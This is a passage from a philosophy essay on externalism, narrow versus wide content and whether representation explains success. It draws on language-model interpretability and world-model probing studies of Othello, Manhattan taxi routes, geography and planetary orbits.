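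Nicholas Shea, who holds that a state's content comes from the outside relations that explain its success, argues that we need representation to capture patterns like this one. Without it, he thinks, we would list separate causes and effects and miss what unites them. Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, agrees that the explanation has to mention the correlation between the internal state and the thing outside, but she holds that saying the state represents that thing adds nothing essential. Shea had anticipated this objection and answered that anyone who accepts the correlations and what they explain has granted him everything he needs, and disagrees only about the word "representation". Egan denies that the disagreement is only about a word, because she thinks the explanation is complete before anyone mentions content.

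Egan has the stronger argument about the bridge feature. On Twin Earth, the sentences and the photograph are also about a single bridge, though a different one from ours. To predict what will activate the feature, the researcher has to know that these inputs concern the same thing, but not which thing it is.

Egan's other criticism of Shea is less convincing. Shea holds that the frog's state represents food, because its correlation with food directly explains how the frog gets fed. Its correlation with small dark things explains this only if we add that small dark things near frogs are usually food. Egan replies that both correlations are equally real, and that only theorists' preferences favor the shorter explanation. But if the small dark things around a frog stopped being edible, it would go on snapping at them and starve. Its meals depend on the correlation with food, whichever explanation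 theorists prefer. Egan could still answer that explaining the frog's meals rather than its eyesight is the scientist's choice.

Her account is also harder to apply to language models than to vision. Scientists have a precise mathematical description of the first stage of vision, so they can drop the word "edge" and still describe what the mechanism does. Nobody has such a description of the bridge feature beyond the weights. The feature's label is closer to another use Egan allows for content, as a placeholder that researchers use to guide their search for a mechanism until they have a theory of it.

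Egan holds that vehicles are as real as anything in a well-confirmed science, and that content depends partly on our interests. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, call these views "uneasy bedfellows". Sparse autoencoders give one reason for unease. Williams and colleagues note that researchers find more or fewer features, and finer or coarser ones, depending on how they set up the experiment, and have no principled way to choose between the results. If so, researchers' interests may help determine the vehicles as well as the content.

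### Narrower labels

Chalmers accepts that one could in principle predict everything an AI system does without mentioning what its states represent. But people might not be able to follow such an explanation, and it would leave out the system's reasons and miss generalizations. He wants researchers to go beyond naming single features and build a "thought log", a running list of a model's goals and judgments. Knowing that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active doesn't show whether the model is representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

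Twin Earth is a difficulty for this project because the right entries in the log may depend on things outside the model. Chalmers suggests several responses, including giving the interpreter facts about the model's surroundings. That amounts to following Cappelen and Dever's advice while still looking inside the model. It is easy for the bridge feature, since we know that Claude's training text came from Earth. Chalmers notes that in other cases it may be unclear how to specify the surroundings, and the relevant facts may be unknown.

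Another way is to log only narrow content, which Claude and its twin share. We would then need a label other than "Golden Gate Bridge", because when we use that name, it refers to our bridge.

Chalmers also suggests a compromise in which we use facts about the surroundings where we have them and otherwise replace names with descriptions, such as "the clear liquid around here" for "water". He thinks we can usually do this without losing much explanatory power, and he seems to be right about the bridge. "The big red suspension bridge that tourists photograph" fits both bridges, and it would still lead a researcher to try a photograph.

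Descriptions work less well for people. Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature for Rosalind Franklin, the scientist whose X-ray images helped to reveal the structure of DNA. Suppose we used that description as the label, and historians then found that a colleague had taken the images. The label would describe the colleague, but the feature would still respond to Franklin's name. We could instead use "the person called Rosalind Franklin", but that label gives us no reason to expect the feature to respond to her portrait. A model may also know little about a less famous person besides a name. Any description we took from the model would then fit many people, just as everything Putnam knew about elms also fitted beeches.

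The phrase "around here" is also harder to interpret for a model than for Oscar. Oscar lives in one place and drinks the water there, but copies of a single model can run in many data centers at once, for users in other countries, after training on text from all over the world. For water, "around here" can mean the planet where people wrote the training text. For the pharmacy on Mill Road, it has to mean the user's town. A researcher who writes such a label has to decide which place it means, which requires considering how the model is connected to its surroundings.

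The word "I" in a label is an easier case. In Chalmers's sample log, a chess program judges with 80% confidence that "If I move Qf8, I will win". Two duplicate programs could make this judgment in games against different opponents, and only one might win. The entry explains why both programs move as they do, much as the belief "I am in danger of being run over" explained why Block's two strangers leaped aside.

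Labels about users are harder to keep narrow. Williams and colleagues ask whether models represent the states and properties of the people they talk to. Suppose a model has a feature labeled "this user is a teenager", and it is active in two conversations with identical text. A fifteen-year-old is typing in one, and an adult who is testing the model is typing in the other. A researcher could change the label to "this conversation reads as if a teenager wrote it" without losing any predictions about the replies, and the new label would be correct in both conversations. But it would no longer imply that the model was wrong about the adult, which she could establish only by finding out who was typing.

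## Does explaining success require wide content?

A researcher can use narrow labels for a model's features to predict its replies, but not to tell when the model is wrong about the person it is talking to. Some philosophers think methodological solipsism fails here. They accept that a system's internal states explain what it does, but argue that we need wide content to explain why it succeeds.

### Two towns with one plan

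Suppose a developer built two towns, Easton and Weston, from a single plan, with the same streets and street names. A delivery company plans its routes in both towns with copies of one language model. The model has no camera or satellite signal. Its map is a list of streets and junctions in its context, and one line lists Mill Bridge as joining the depot's side of the river to the hospital's. One morning, the dispatcher in each town asks for the quickest way from the depot to the hospital. The weights, input text and random numbers are the same, so both copies write the same directions, which lead over the bridge.

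The van reaches the hospital in Easton, where the bridge is open, but stops at a barrier in Weston, where the council closed the bridge overnight.

The case for looking outside the model takes three steps:

1. Internal duplicates can differ in whether they succeed.
2. Whatever the duplicates share is there in both the success and the failure, so it cannot explain the difference.
3. An explanation of the difference therefore has to mention something outside them.

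This argument is sound, but it concerns only the difference between the two trips. The list of streets still helps explain why the Easton van arrived, since a scrambled list would have sent it somewhere else. And the "something outside" could simply be the barrier, as it was the lock in the case of the locksmith's key.

Papineau (1993), in *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, distinguishes explanations of behavior from explanations of results. We explain why a person acted by saying that she wanted something and believed the action would bring it about. Papineau thinks truth and reference play no part in this explanation, because the beliefs and desires serve only as internal causes. To explain why she got what she wanted, we add that her belief was true.

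We don't have to decide whether the model has beliefs. If the list plays the role of a belief and the dispatcher's request plays the role of a desire, the explanation of behavior applies to both vans, but the explanation of results applies only to the one that arrived.

### Internal role plus the facts

An internalist can treat the two trips the way Egan's approach treats the deleted file. The same internal causes explain both sets of directions, and the open bridge or the barrier explains how each trip turned out. Papineau describes this kind of reply as a two-stage account that first explains the behavior and then its result, without mentioning truth.

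The reply is stronger because reference seems to make no difference to whether the vans arrive. The two copies' lists are about different bridges, and they still would be if both bridges were open, but then both vans would arrive. If instead one copy planned the Weston trip on Monday and another planned it on Tuesday, after the closure, both lists would be about the same bridge, but only Monday's van would get through.

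Wrenn makes a general argument of this kind in *Practical Success and the Nature of Truth*. Philip Kitcher had held that explaining people's systematic success requires truth to consist in causal connections between representations and the world. Wrenn answers that those connections are irrelevant to explaining practical success. For example, the company could have taken its list from a video game set in an invented town whose streets, by coincidence, exactly match Easton's. On a causal theory of reference, no line in that list would be about Easton, but the van would still reach the hospital.

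In the video game case, though, the internalist has to rely on more than the fact that the bridge was open. The list matches the streets, which is a relation between something in the model's context and something outside it. This match matters when we want to explain more than one trip. Suppose that nearly every van in Easton arrives, while in a third town, where the company loaded a ten-year-old list, vans often end up in dead ends. For each trip we can cite the bridge or one-way street that mattered, but a manager who asks why the two towns differ wants to hear that Easton's list is accurate and the other town's is not.

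Papineau thinks we miss a general pattern if we give only the two-stage explanations. He gives this point little weight, because he finds arguments from the importance of patterns notoriously inconclusive. Some philosophers hold that "true" is only a convenience, so calling the list accurate is just a quick way of asserting all its lines. Papineau would ask them for an account of what each line means, because we can't assert the lines without knowing which streets they are about.

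An internalist could answer that the match between a map's lines and the streets is no more mysterious than the fit between a key's notches and a lock's pins, and that we don't call the notches true. If this is right, general explanations of success need a relation between a system and its surroundings, but they don't need content. Philosophers who think these explanations do need content have to show how a representation differs from a key.

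### Using a believer as evidence

Around 1980, Hartry Field and Stephen Schiffer gave a reason for attributing truth conditions that holds even if internal roles explain everything a person does. We use other people's beliefs as evidence about the world. When a friend comes in from the garden believing that it is raining, we take an umbrella. To do this, we need to connect the belief with the weather, even if we have no interest in explaining anything our friend does.

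Drivers could use the planner in the same way. Suppose the road authority corrects the list every hour, and a driver in Easton notices that the planner has started to avoid Mill Bridge. He can infer that the bridge has closed. He could not infer this even from a complete description of the model's activations unless he also knew that the list was about Easton, since the same directions from the other copy would be evidence about the bridge in Weston.

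This gives people a good reason to attribute wide content to a system, but it doesn't show that the content explains the system's success. The driver could treat the planner as he treats smoke, as a sign of something else. Smoke indicates only fire, whereas a single way of reading the list covers every street in Easton, including streets the driver has never seen. That makes the list more like a language than like smoke, but the coverage is still a fact about how useful the list is to him.

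### Defining truth by success

A bolder proposal defines content partly in terms of success. In 1927, Frank Ramsey suggested that we could call a chicken's avoidance of certain caterpillars a belief that they are poisonous, because avoiding them is useful if and only if they are poisonous. J. T. Whyte extended the idea to all beliefs in 1990, proposing that a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that the actions it causes will fulfill the desires behind them. *Success semantics* (Nanay, 2012) examines this view. On Whyte's account, the planner's line about Mill Bridge means that vans can cross there, because directions that rely on the line work when vans can cross.

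If success semantics is correct, every explanation of success involves wide content by definition. But the theory faces several problems, most of which the planner illustrates.

A route depends on many lines of the list, so one true line doesn't guarantee that the route will succeed. Supporters of the theory answer that each line contributes to many routes. The line about Mill Bridge helps lead vans to the hospital when combined with some lines, and to the school or the station when combined with others. We could work out what all the lines mean at once, as we solve simultaneous equations.

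Papineau points out that this still leaves too much open, because the theory explains truth by the fulfillment of desires, and what would fulfill a desire depends on what the desire represents. Suppose we read "hospital" as meaning the school, both in the dispatcher's request and in the list. Whyte's principle still holds, because a driver who follows directions to the school will reach the school, which on this reading is what the dispatcher asked for. Papineau compares the theory to a single equation with two unknowns. He uses a desire's history to determine what it represents, so that a desire is for whatever result led evolution or learning to favor it in the past.

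Papineau also has to account for false beliefs that are useful. Natural selection may have disposed people to believe, before a battle, that they won't be hurt, because those who believe this don't flinch. If a belief were true whenever it was useful, this one might count as true even of someone about to be injured. Papineau instead defines truth by the satisfaction of desires. He imagines Cuthbert Coward, who would rather stay unscratched than win. If someone convinces Cuthbert that he is safe, he will fight and get hurt. His false belief may serve a biological purpose by winning him a share of the spoils, but it frustrates his desire to stay unhurt.

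The closed bridge is a harder case for success semantics. According to the list, Mill Bridge joins the two sides of the river, and in Weston it still does. So every line may be true even though the van fails to arrive. Nanay takes an objection of this kind from the philosophers Simon Blackburn and Robert Brandom. In his example, a man correctly believes that there are cookies in the cupboard and that the cupboard is in the kitchen, but he doesn't get any because, unknown to him, the cupboard is locked.

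Whyte replied that anyone who acts also believes that nothing will get in the way, and that this is the man's mistaken belief. Nanay argues that this reply fails however we define the extra belief. If it is a belief people need in order to act, then believing they have some chance of success is enough, and that belief can be true even if they fail. If it is whatever belief would guarantee success if true, the theory is true by definition and uninformative. Nanay adds that not believing there is an obstacle is different from believing there is none. The planner illustrates this, since its list may have no way to record closures, in which case nothing in it becomes false when a bridge closes.

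In this version of the example, the internalist has the better explanation, because the barrier, rather than any false state, explains the failure. If the list had described the bridge as open, we could have blamed the list.

Nanay thinks that part of Ramsey's idea survives for the simple states that directly guide action. Ramsey did not extend it to beliefs that people express in words. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to apply success semantics to a language model, whose inputs and outputs are all text.

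### Is the explanation circular?

In 1996, Peter Godfrey-Smith argued that theories like Whyte's tie content too closely to success for content to explain success. If a true belief is by definition one that makes actions succeed, then explaining a success by the truth of a belief seems empty, like saying that a pill puts people to sleep because it has the power to cause sleep.

Fisher argues the opposite in *Representational Content and the Keys to Success*. He holds that attributions of content do explain success well, and that they can do so only on a theory that links content to success by definition.

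This can make sense because the definition and the explanation can concern different occasions. Suppose the line about Mill Bridge gets its meaning, that vans can cross there, from many earlier trips on which routes that relied on it worked when vans could cross. This morning's trip is not one of those. To say that the line was true this morning is to say that vans could cross the bridge then, which might have been false. Similarly, we could define a poison as a substance that kills people who swallow it, and still learn something from being told that someone died of poison and not of a heart attack.

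This answers the charge of emptiness but not the internalist's reply. The van got across this morning because of the state of the bridge. The earlier trips only justify describing that state by saying that the line was true.

Ruth Millikan and Papineau define a representation's content by the conditions under which it was useful in the past. Nicholas Shea once thought that Godfrey-Smith's criticism counted against them, and proposed that a representation must also carry information about what it represents, by correlating with it. Millikan replied that her theory doesn't need this addition, since we can explain successful behavior by the truth of the representations that motivate it, without mentioning information.

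### Shea on what the system exploits

*Naturalising Representational Content* (Shea, 2013) compares a description of a system's internal causes to a wiring diagram. Shea agrees that the diagram can be complete without mentioning content, and that it stays the same whatever environment the system is in. But he says that labeling its parts with contents shows how the system connects with its environment and how that kind of internal organization solves the problem the system faces.

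*Representation in Cognitive Science* (Shea 2018) develops this into a theory that defines success without mentioning content. An outcome counts as a success if the system can produce it in a variety of circumstances and some process has stabilized the behavior that leads to it. That process may be natural selection, learning from feedback, or the behavior's contribution to keeping the organism alive. A rat that finds food in a maze from many starting points succeeds in this sense.

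Some states inside the rat correlate with features of the maze, or have a structure that matches its layout. If the rat's brain uses one of these relations to get the rat to the food, that relation gives the states their content. A correct representation then explains why the rat succeeds, and an incorrect one explains why it fails.

Shea takes the internalist's reply seriously and calls it the "factorized" explanation. It divides what happens into the environment's effects on the system's inputs, the internal steps from inputs to outputs, and the outputs' effects on the environment. He agrees that for some systems this is all we need. When someone fires a rifle, a finger moves the trigger, the trigger releases the firing pin, the pin ignites the charge and the bullet flies off. Saying that the pin represents the finger's movement would only relabel a step already in the causal story. Shea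 thinks the same of certain bacteria that philosophers often describe as representing a direction. These bacteria contain tiny magnets and swim along the earth's magnetic field, and they line up with it even when dead.

Shea's example of a system that needs more than a factorized explanation is a monkey that learns to choose whichever of two buckets contains more objects. The objects may look different each time or be presented as sounds, and the monkey can reach for the bucket with many different movements. A factorized explanation treats these as separate causal chains. We cover all of them at once if we say that the monkey keeps track of how many objects there are. Shea compares the factorized explanation to watching the thumbs of a teenager playing a phone game, whose movements look random until we see the screen.

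The planner has this feature as well. Dispatchers can ask for the hospital in many different words and from any address, and the directions differ every time. The successful trips are alike in that their directions follow streets that exist and connect.

This is a good argument against an internalist who allows only internal roles and particular facts such as the open bridge. It is less decisive against Egan, who includes general relations to the surroundings in her theory and treats content as a gloss on them. Shea has a further point against opponents who only list separate correlations. In living things, reliable outcomes, a history that favored them and internal states that track the surroundings tend to occur together, so a scientist who finds some of these can expect to find the others. The word "representation" refers to this cluster. A key's fit with its lock falls outside the cluster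 because the key has no internal process that tracks anything.

Shea's theory has the strange consequence that an internal duplicate of a person can have states without content. Philosophers imagine lightning striking a swamp and by chance producing a replica of a person, like the one in Stich's argument. Shea accepts that we could predict the replica's movements as well as the original's, but he holds that its states have no content when it first appears, because nothing it does yet counts as a success. Once it has begun to learn and to keep itself alive, it has successes, and its states can have contents that explain them.

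Suppose that a random number generator happened to produce the planner's weights. The first van to follow its directions would reach the hospital just as the Easton van did. Shea could say that this was not yet a success, though the people waiting for the delivery would probably call it one. He could also say that the company's intentions determine what counts as success, as a designer's intentions do for other machines. The theory would then have to start from the contents of people's goals.

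### Do scientists explain success at all?

Rupert (2021), in *Representation in Cognitive Science: Content without Function*, a response to Shea's book, denies that it is cognitive science's job to explain success. Meteorologists don't explain hurricanes as failures of the weather or sunny days as successes, even though we may call one bad and the other good. Similarly, he argues, cognitive scientists explain patterns in behavior that we would not expect by chance. For example, a child who has read a page gives answers that correlate with the text, and a theory can explain that correlation without considering whether a parent is pleased with the child's marks.

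Some of the behavior that cognitive scientists study has no obvious standard of success. Rupert mentions people who throw a broken can opener across the room in frustration, and people who refuse to eat fudge shaped like feces even though they know it is fudge. After a brief, unnoticed exposure to the word "stamp", a person is more likely to write "lamp" when listing furniture. Rupert expects representations to help explain all of these behaviors.

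Rupert's objection counts against making success essential to content, but it does much less to help the solipsist. The planner's directions correlate with the layout of Easton, and we can ask why even if we don't care whether anyone gets a delivery. An answer has to mention Easton and the people who compiled the list by surveying its streets. Rupert also allows that relations between internal states and the world could explain how reliable patterns of behavior become stable, even if we stop calling the patterns successes.

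### Which tasks count for a model trained on text?

It is fairly easy to say what counts as success for a rat in a maze, but not for a model whose inputs and outputs are only text. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that what such a model represents depends partly on what counts as success for it.

Williams starts from a thought experiment by Bender and Koller. Two people on separate desert islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the line and answers one of the people itself. It may reply sensibly to messages about coconuts, but it has no way of connecting the word with coconuts. Bender and Koller think models trained only on text are in the same position.

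Some philosophers and researchers reply that the arrangement of states inside a model can match the arrangement of things outside it. This kind of match, called a structural correspondence, is thought to help rats represent places. Each of a rat's "place cells" is most active in a particular location, and the cells for neighboring locations tend to be active together. The rat may use this network of cells to find a short route.

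Williams warns that structural correspondences are easy to find. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in a distant galaxy, but the match would have nothing to do with how the frog gets along. So, following Shea, he requires that the system exploit the correspondence in a way that explains its successful performance.

Part of this requirement concerns only the inside of the system, which has to respond to the relation in question. Suppose neurons differ slightly in color, and by chance their shades match some structure in the world. Nothing in the brain responds to the shades, so they represent nothing. Williams finds a more promising case in an experiment by Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick. They gave language models a prompt that named Paris as the capital of France and then asked for the capital of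 Poland. In certain layers, the network added a particular list of numbers to its activations, which changed the answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same numbers while the model was processing "China", the answer tended to become "Beijing", though in 37% of cases adding them had no effect. The result suggests that the network uses a relation between countries and capitals, and finding it did not require looking outside the network.

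The rest of the requirement does involve something outside the model, because the model's success has to depend on how closely its internal structure matches what it is supposed to represent. Williams sees a difficulty here that doesn't arise for the rat. Most people know that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, so the patterns in what they write match the facts about capitals. A model whose internal structure matches those facts may only be tracking the patterns in the writing, in which case its match with the real capitals would be a side effect.

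Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, the news spreads slowly, and nobody retrains the model, so it still answers "Warsaw". The model now fails if its task is to name the capital, but it still succeeds if its task is to predict the next word people are likely to write, because most people still write "Warsaw". A run from before the move and a run from after it can be internal duplicates, like the two copies of the route planner. But on the second description of the task, both runs succeed, so the argument from duplicates has no difference in success to explain.

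Williams chooses between these descriptions by looking at how the model came to behave as it does. Training on text corrects a model only for failing to predict the next word, so if people often write something false, the model learns to predict the falsehood. When companies then train the model on human ratings of honesty and helpfulness, the truth of a reply can affect whether the model learns to give similar replies. Williams concludes that a model trained only on text has the task of producing likely text, and that training on ratings can add the task of saying what is true.

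This is plausible as long as the raters check the facts. A rater who hasn't heard about Kraków will approve of "Warsaw" too, and if most raters are like this, one could equally say that the training favors replies that seem true to people. Whether the training selects for truth or for what raters believe is true depends on how carefully the company runs it.

Even a model whose only task is to predict text might represent real capitals as a step toward doing so. To imitate someone who is bad at geography, for instance, it could start from the correct capital and then move away from it, or it could rely on word patterns alone. Williams proposes testing this by changing the activations in some layer to match the real capitals more closely, and separately to match the word patterns more closely, then seeing which change improves the model's performance more. The test works only where the two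 differ, as they probably do for Australia, which people may mention together with Sydney more often than with its capital, Canberra.

The researchers would also have to measure the right kind of improvement. They should count likely words for a model that has only learned to predict text, and true answers for a model trained to give them. Experiments on models' internal maps of the world come close to this test. But the one Williams discusses varied how closely the activations matched the real map, and not how closely they matched the word patterns. It also scored models that had only learned to predict text by whether their answers were true.

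## Do models' internal maps explain when they succeed and fail?

Several groups have trained models on sequences that come from something with a known structure, such as a game, a street plan or an orbit, and then compared that structure with the models. Most of these experiments compare different models in the same world, whereas the Easton and Weston example had one model in two towns. Whatever makes one model succeed where another fails is therefore inside the models. We could describe only its internal role, add facts about the world, or say that the model has an accurate or inaccurate map.

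### A board that researchers could edit

Kenneth Li and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind using Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board and turn over each other's discs. The researchers trained a network on lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or a picture of the board, and it learned to continue the lists with legal moves. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) report in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that probes could then read from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

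The probes might have computed the board themselves from a record of the moves, so Li and colleagues also edited the activations, much as in an interchange intervention. When they changed the activations a probe used to read a square's color, the network's next moves changed to fit the edited board.

After such an edit, the network's moves are legal on the edited board, even when they are illegal in the actual game. A single false description of the board predicts them, as we would expect from a system with an inaccurate map.

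No real board is involved. The list of moves determines where every disc is, so internal duplicates can't differ in success, just as in the mango story. The researchers need the rules of the game to say that a move is legal, but the rules apply to an imaginary board as well as a wooden one. An internal role and the rules are therefore enough to explain the result, and "the network's board" is a convenient name for the state that has this role.

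### Places and dates

Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained linear probes to predict real locations and dates from the activations of Llama-2, an earlier open model from Meta. They tested tens of thousands of places and historical figures. Each prompt contained only a name, so the right answer depended on facts outside the prompt. The probes scored 0.88 to 0.91 for latitude and longitude and 0.79 to 0.84 for the year a person died, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that such models learn more than superficial statistics about words.

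In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tested how well superficial statistics would do by replacing the activations with word vectors, lists of numbers that record which other words a word tends to appear near. Each word has one fixed vector, and a name's vector is the average of its words' vectors. On the same data, these vectors scored 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for the year of death.

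Averaged word vectors can't distinguish two places with the same name, so Barenholtz also tried vectors for individual Wikipedia articles. These scored 0.79 for coordinates and 0.80 for year of death. On the same names, a version of Llama-2 with seven billion weights scored about 0.9 and 0.82.

Probes can do this well because people write differently about different parts of the world. The vectors of eastern place names tend to be close to those of words in British spelling, such as "organising", while the vectors of western place names tend to be close to those of American universities, such as Purdue.

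Llama-2 kept an advantage with places. Half of the predictions from its activations were within about 760 kilometers of the true location, compared with about 2,450 kilometers for the article vectors. But much of the advantage came from putting places in the right country, and a method that always guesses the middle of the right country scores 0.96. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was only 0.35 for Llama-2, though it was 0.06 for one set of word vectors.

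Barenholtz also trained a probe on places from all continents but one, then tested it on the continent left out. Every method did worse than guessing the same average location for every place. The test is harsh because a probe trained without American cities may be unable to learn how a model encodes American longitudes. Barenholtz does not conclude that models lack internal maps, and notes that larger models might do better.

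Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why text would produce these readouts. They start from a regularity in how often two words, *i* and *j*, occur near each other:

P(*i*, *j*) = P(*i*) × P(*j*) × C(*d*)

P(*i*) and P(*j*) are the frequencies of the two words, and C depends only on *d*, the distance in time or space between the things they name. So March occurs with May about as often as September does with November, after adjusting for how common each word is.

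Real text comes close to this pattern. Karkada and colleagues proved that in a simple word-vector model trained on such text, the vectors' main components vary as sine and cosine waves with the date or position. For months, the first sine and cosine form a circle. For years, a linear probe can combine several waves to recover the year. The predicted shapes also matched the activations of large language models. The circle of months remained even when the researchers removed every sentence in which two months occur together, because many other words vary with the season.

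*Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) reports that longitude in one model seems to form a loop, as it does on a globe. The same theory could explain this. If people write about Fiji together with Samoa, which lies just across the 180° meridian, then the pattern of which places are mentioned together in text also forms a loop.

The match between the model's states and the structure of text therefore explains most of what the probes found. People mention neighboring towns together because the towns are neighbors, so geography helps explain why the model's states are arranged as they are. It doesn't explain what any of those states does when the model answers a question.

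### Manhattan from taxi rides

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether models could navigate Manhattan. They used records of taxi pickups and drop-offs and a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Each training text gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes under simulated traffic, and a third from routes that wandered at random.

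The models did very well on ordinary tests. Nearly every turn they predicted was possible, and the first model found the shortest route 97% of the time for pairs of places not in its training data. Probes could usually read the current intersection from the activations.

Vafa and colleagues argued that predicting one possible turn at a time is too easy a test. They imagined a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that picks a column at random, without keeping track of the board, would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

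Their harder test used two different routes to the same intersection with the same destination, so the possible ways of continuing were the same. The researchers sampled continuations from the model after one route and checked whether it gave every turn in them a probability above 1% after the other. They also simulated detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with a different possible one and letting it carry on to the destination.

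| Training routes | Probe finds the intersection | Two routes to one place treated alike | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced | Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 10% | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 92% | 5% | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random | 99% | 50% | 99% | 99% | 100% |

Nine times out of ten, a probe could find the right intersection from the internal states of the models trained on shortest routes, but these models still got lost after a few detours. In this case, a match between internal states and the city was not enough for success, presumably because the models chose their turns in some other way.

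The researchers needed to know the streets of Manhattan to identify a model's failures, because a turn is invalid when there is no street for it. They didn't need to compare those streets with anything inside the model. Training plausibly explains the difference between the models. A model trained only on shortest routes has had little practice continuing from places an efficient driver wouldn't go, whereas the other model's random routes included drivers wandering.

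An inaccurate map might explain why the models failed. Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the map implied by 6,400 of each model's routes. They kept the real intersections in place, used real streets wherever they could, and added a false street only when a route required one. The map for the model trained on random routes had some streets that left an intersection in the wrong direction and others that would have had to pass over the streets in between. Occasional slips don't account for this, because when the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

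The taxi models' predictions at a corner depended on the route taken there, so no single map, accurate or not, fits them. Someone using a ten-year-old map, by contrast, would make the same mistake at the same corner whatever route they took. The edited Othello network was easier to describe as having a false picture of the board, because a single board position accounted for its moves.

Incoherence of this kind can show up in the routes. Suppose that in one route, going east from an intersection leads to a second intersection, and in another route, it leads to a third. If each street leads to one place, at least one route is wrong. A researcher could find this contradiction without a map of Manhattan, but she would need one to learn which route was wrong, or whether both were.

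The map with flyovers came from the model trained on random routes, which handled detours best, so an incoherent map does not by itself predict failure on detours. But when Vafa and colleagues chose starts and destinations at random across Manhattan, instead of the way they had for training, the share of valid routes fell from over 95% to between 65% and 80% across all three models. In a separate test of whether a model accepts different continuations at different places, the model trained on random routes scored 99% or more, while the other two scored below 40%. Handling detours seems to have depended more on distinguishing places than on treating every route to the same place alike.

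### Which board does the network use?

Vafa and colleagues applied the same tests to two of Li's Othello networks, one trained on championship games and the other on artificially generated games. Both had passed the usual tests. But when two sequences of moves led to the same board, the championship network almost never treated them alike, while the other network did so 98% of the time. When the researchers replaced 10% of moves with random legal ones, the championship network completed 5% of its games without an illegal move, compared with 97% for the other network.

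The network trained on artificial games provides the most favorable result for the view that an accurate map explains success. It responds to the board and not to the order in which the discs were placed, which explains why it can continue from positions that no sensible player would reach. An internalist can say instead that many different lists of moves put the network in states with the same effects. But she has to work out the boards to know in advance which lists these would be.

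A chess study gives less support to explanations of this kind. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 models on lists of chess moves, taken either from random games or from games played by people and chess programs. They then had each model play against a program that made only legal moves, chosen to make an illegal reply as likely as possible. Every model made at least one illegal reply. One model trained on ten million random games made an illegal move in 97% of its games against this program, compared with 67% against an opponent that moved at random.

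Balogh and Jelasity also tried an opponent that chose whichever legal move most confused a probe for the positions of the pieces. If a model's moves depended on the board that the probe read, this opponent should have caused more illegal moves. But for all twelve models trained on random games, it was worse at causing them than an opponent that moved at random. They concluded that in most of their models, the board read by the probe had no causal role in choosing the next move.

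We therefore can't attribute the illegal moves to errors in the board the probe decoded. But the probe read only the last layer, so the models might have used a different record of the board in earlier layers. We need the rules of chess to identify an illegal move, as we needed street maps to identify an invalid turn, but we don't know what went wrong inside these models.

A network may also track only part of the board. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes Othello networks that were trained further to output the whole board. Even when the predicted board was wrong, its legal moves often matched those on the true board. Two boards with the same legal moves call for the same predictions, so training on moves does little to make a network distinguish them. That training still helped with other tasks. One test asked which color had more discs. A transformer,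 the type of network behind most language models, was right 96% of the time if it had first learned to predict moves and 75% if it had not.

### Planets and the laws that move them

The main experiment in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* tested whether a model that learns to predict planets' orbits also learns Isaac Newton's mechanics. Johannes Kepler could make such predictions in the seventeenth century because he had found that orbits are ellipses. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that grows with the masses of the two bodies and shrinks with the square of the distance between them.

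They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the planets' next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions scored above 0.9999 on the scale used for the place probes.

To test whether the model had learned Newton's mechanics, the researchers fine-tuned copies of it on 100 small datasets. Each dataset paired 100 points on orbits with numbers calculated from the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities, which determine how an orbit continues in Newton's theory. If the model represented orbits by these quantities, the copies should make similar predictions for orbits with similar values. But they often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

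They also trained the model to predict the force on a planet. It did poorly on our solar system, even after seeing the true force at 1% of the points. For a larger set of simulated systems, they used a program to search for the formula that best fit the model's predictions. Five samples of the predictions gave five different formulas, and three of these didn't include the distance between the planet and its sun. A simple method given the true masses and positions recovered Newton's formula every time.

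Vafa and colleagues wrote that the model extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. The formulas are weak evidence for that, since the search program returns some formula for any predictions, however poor. In a smaller test, three chatbot models from 2025, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also predicted forces poorly in most cases. But the prompts did not explain that the numbers were forces, and much stronger models have appeared since.

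Whether the model failed depends on the task. It predicted orbits almost perfectly, so its lack of Newton's mechanics explains errors only on the new tasks. To count the model's answers there as errors, the researchers had to compare them with the true forces, which they did without looking at its activations.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked inside the released model and found a likely cause. The 2025 study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token. Each token is represented by a list of numbers that starts out random, so before training, the lists for neighboring intervals are no more alike than those for distant ones. After training, a linear probe for position scored only about 0.86, and points from a circular orbit had turned into four blurred clouds. Liu and colleagues argue that the network cannot work out distances,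 let alone forces, without accurate positions.

This diagnosis compares internal structure with space, but the researchers could have described the same problem in terms of token order, by saying that the lists for neighboring numbers were not close together. That description requires a convention that pairs tokens with numbers, as with the adding network, but it doesn't mention planets. So this need not be a case in which an inaccurate map of space explains a failure. The diagnosis also doesn't explain the model's success, since the model predicted orbits almost perfectly despite its blurred map.

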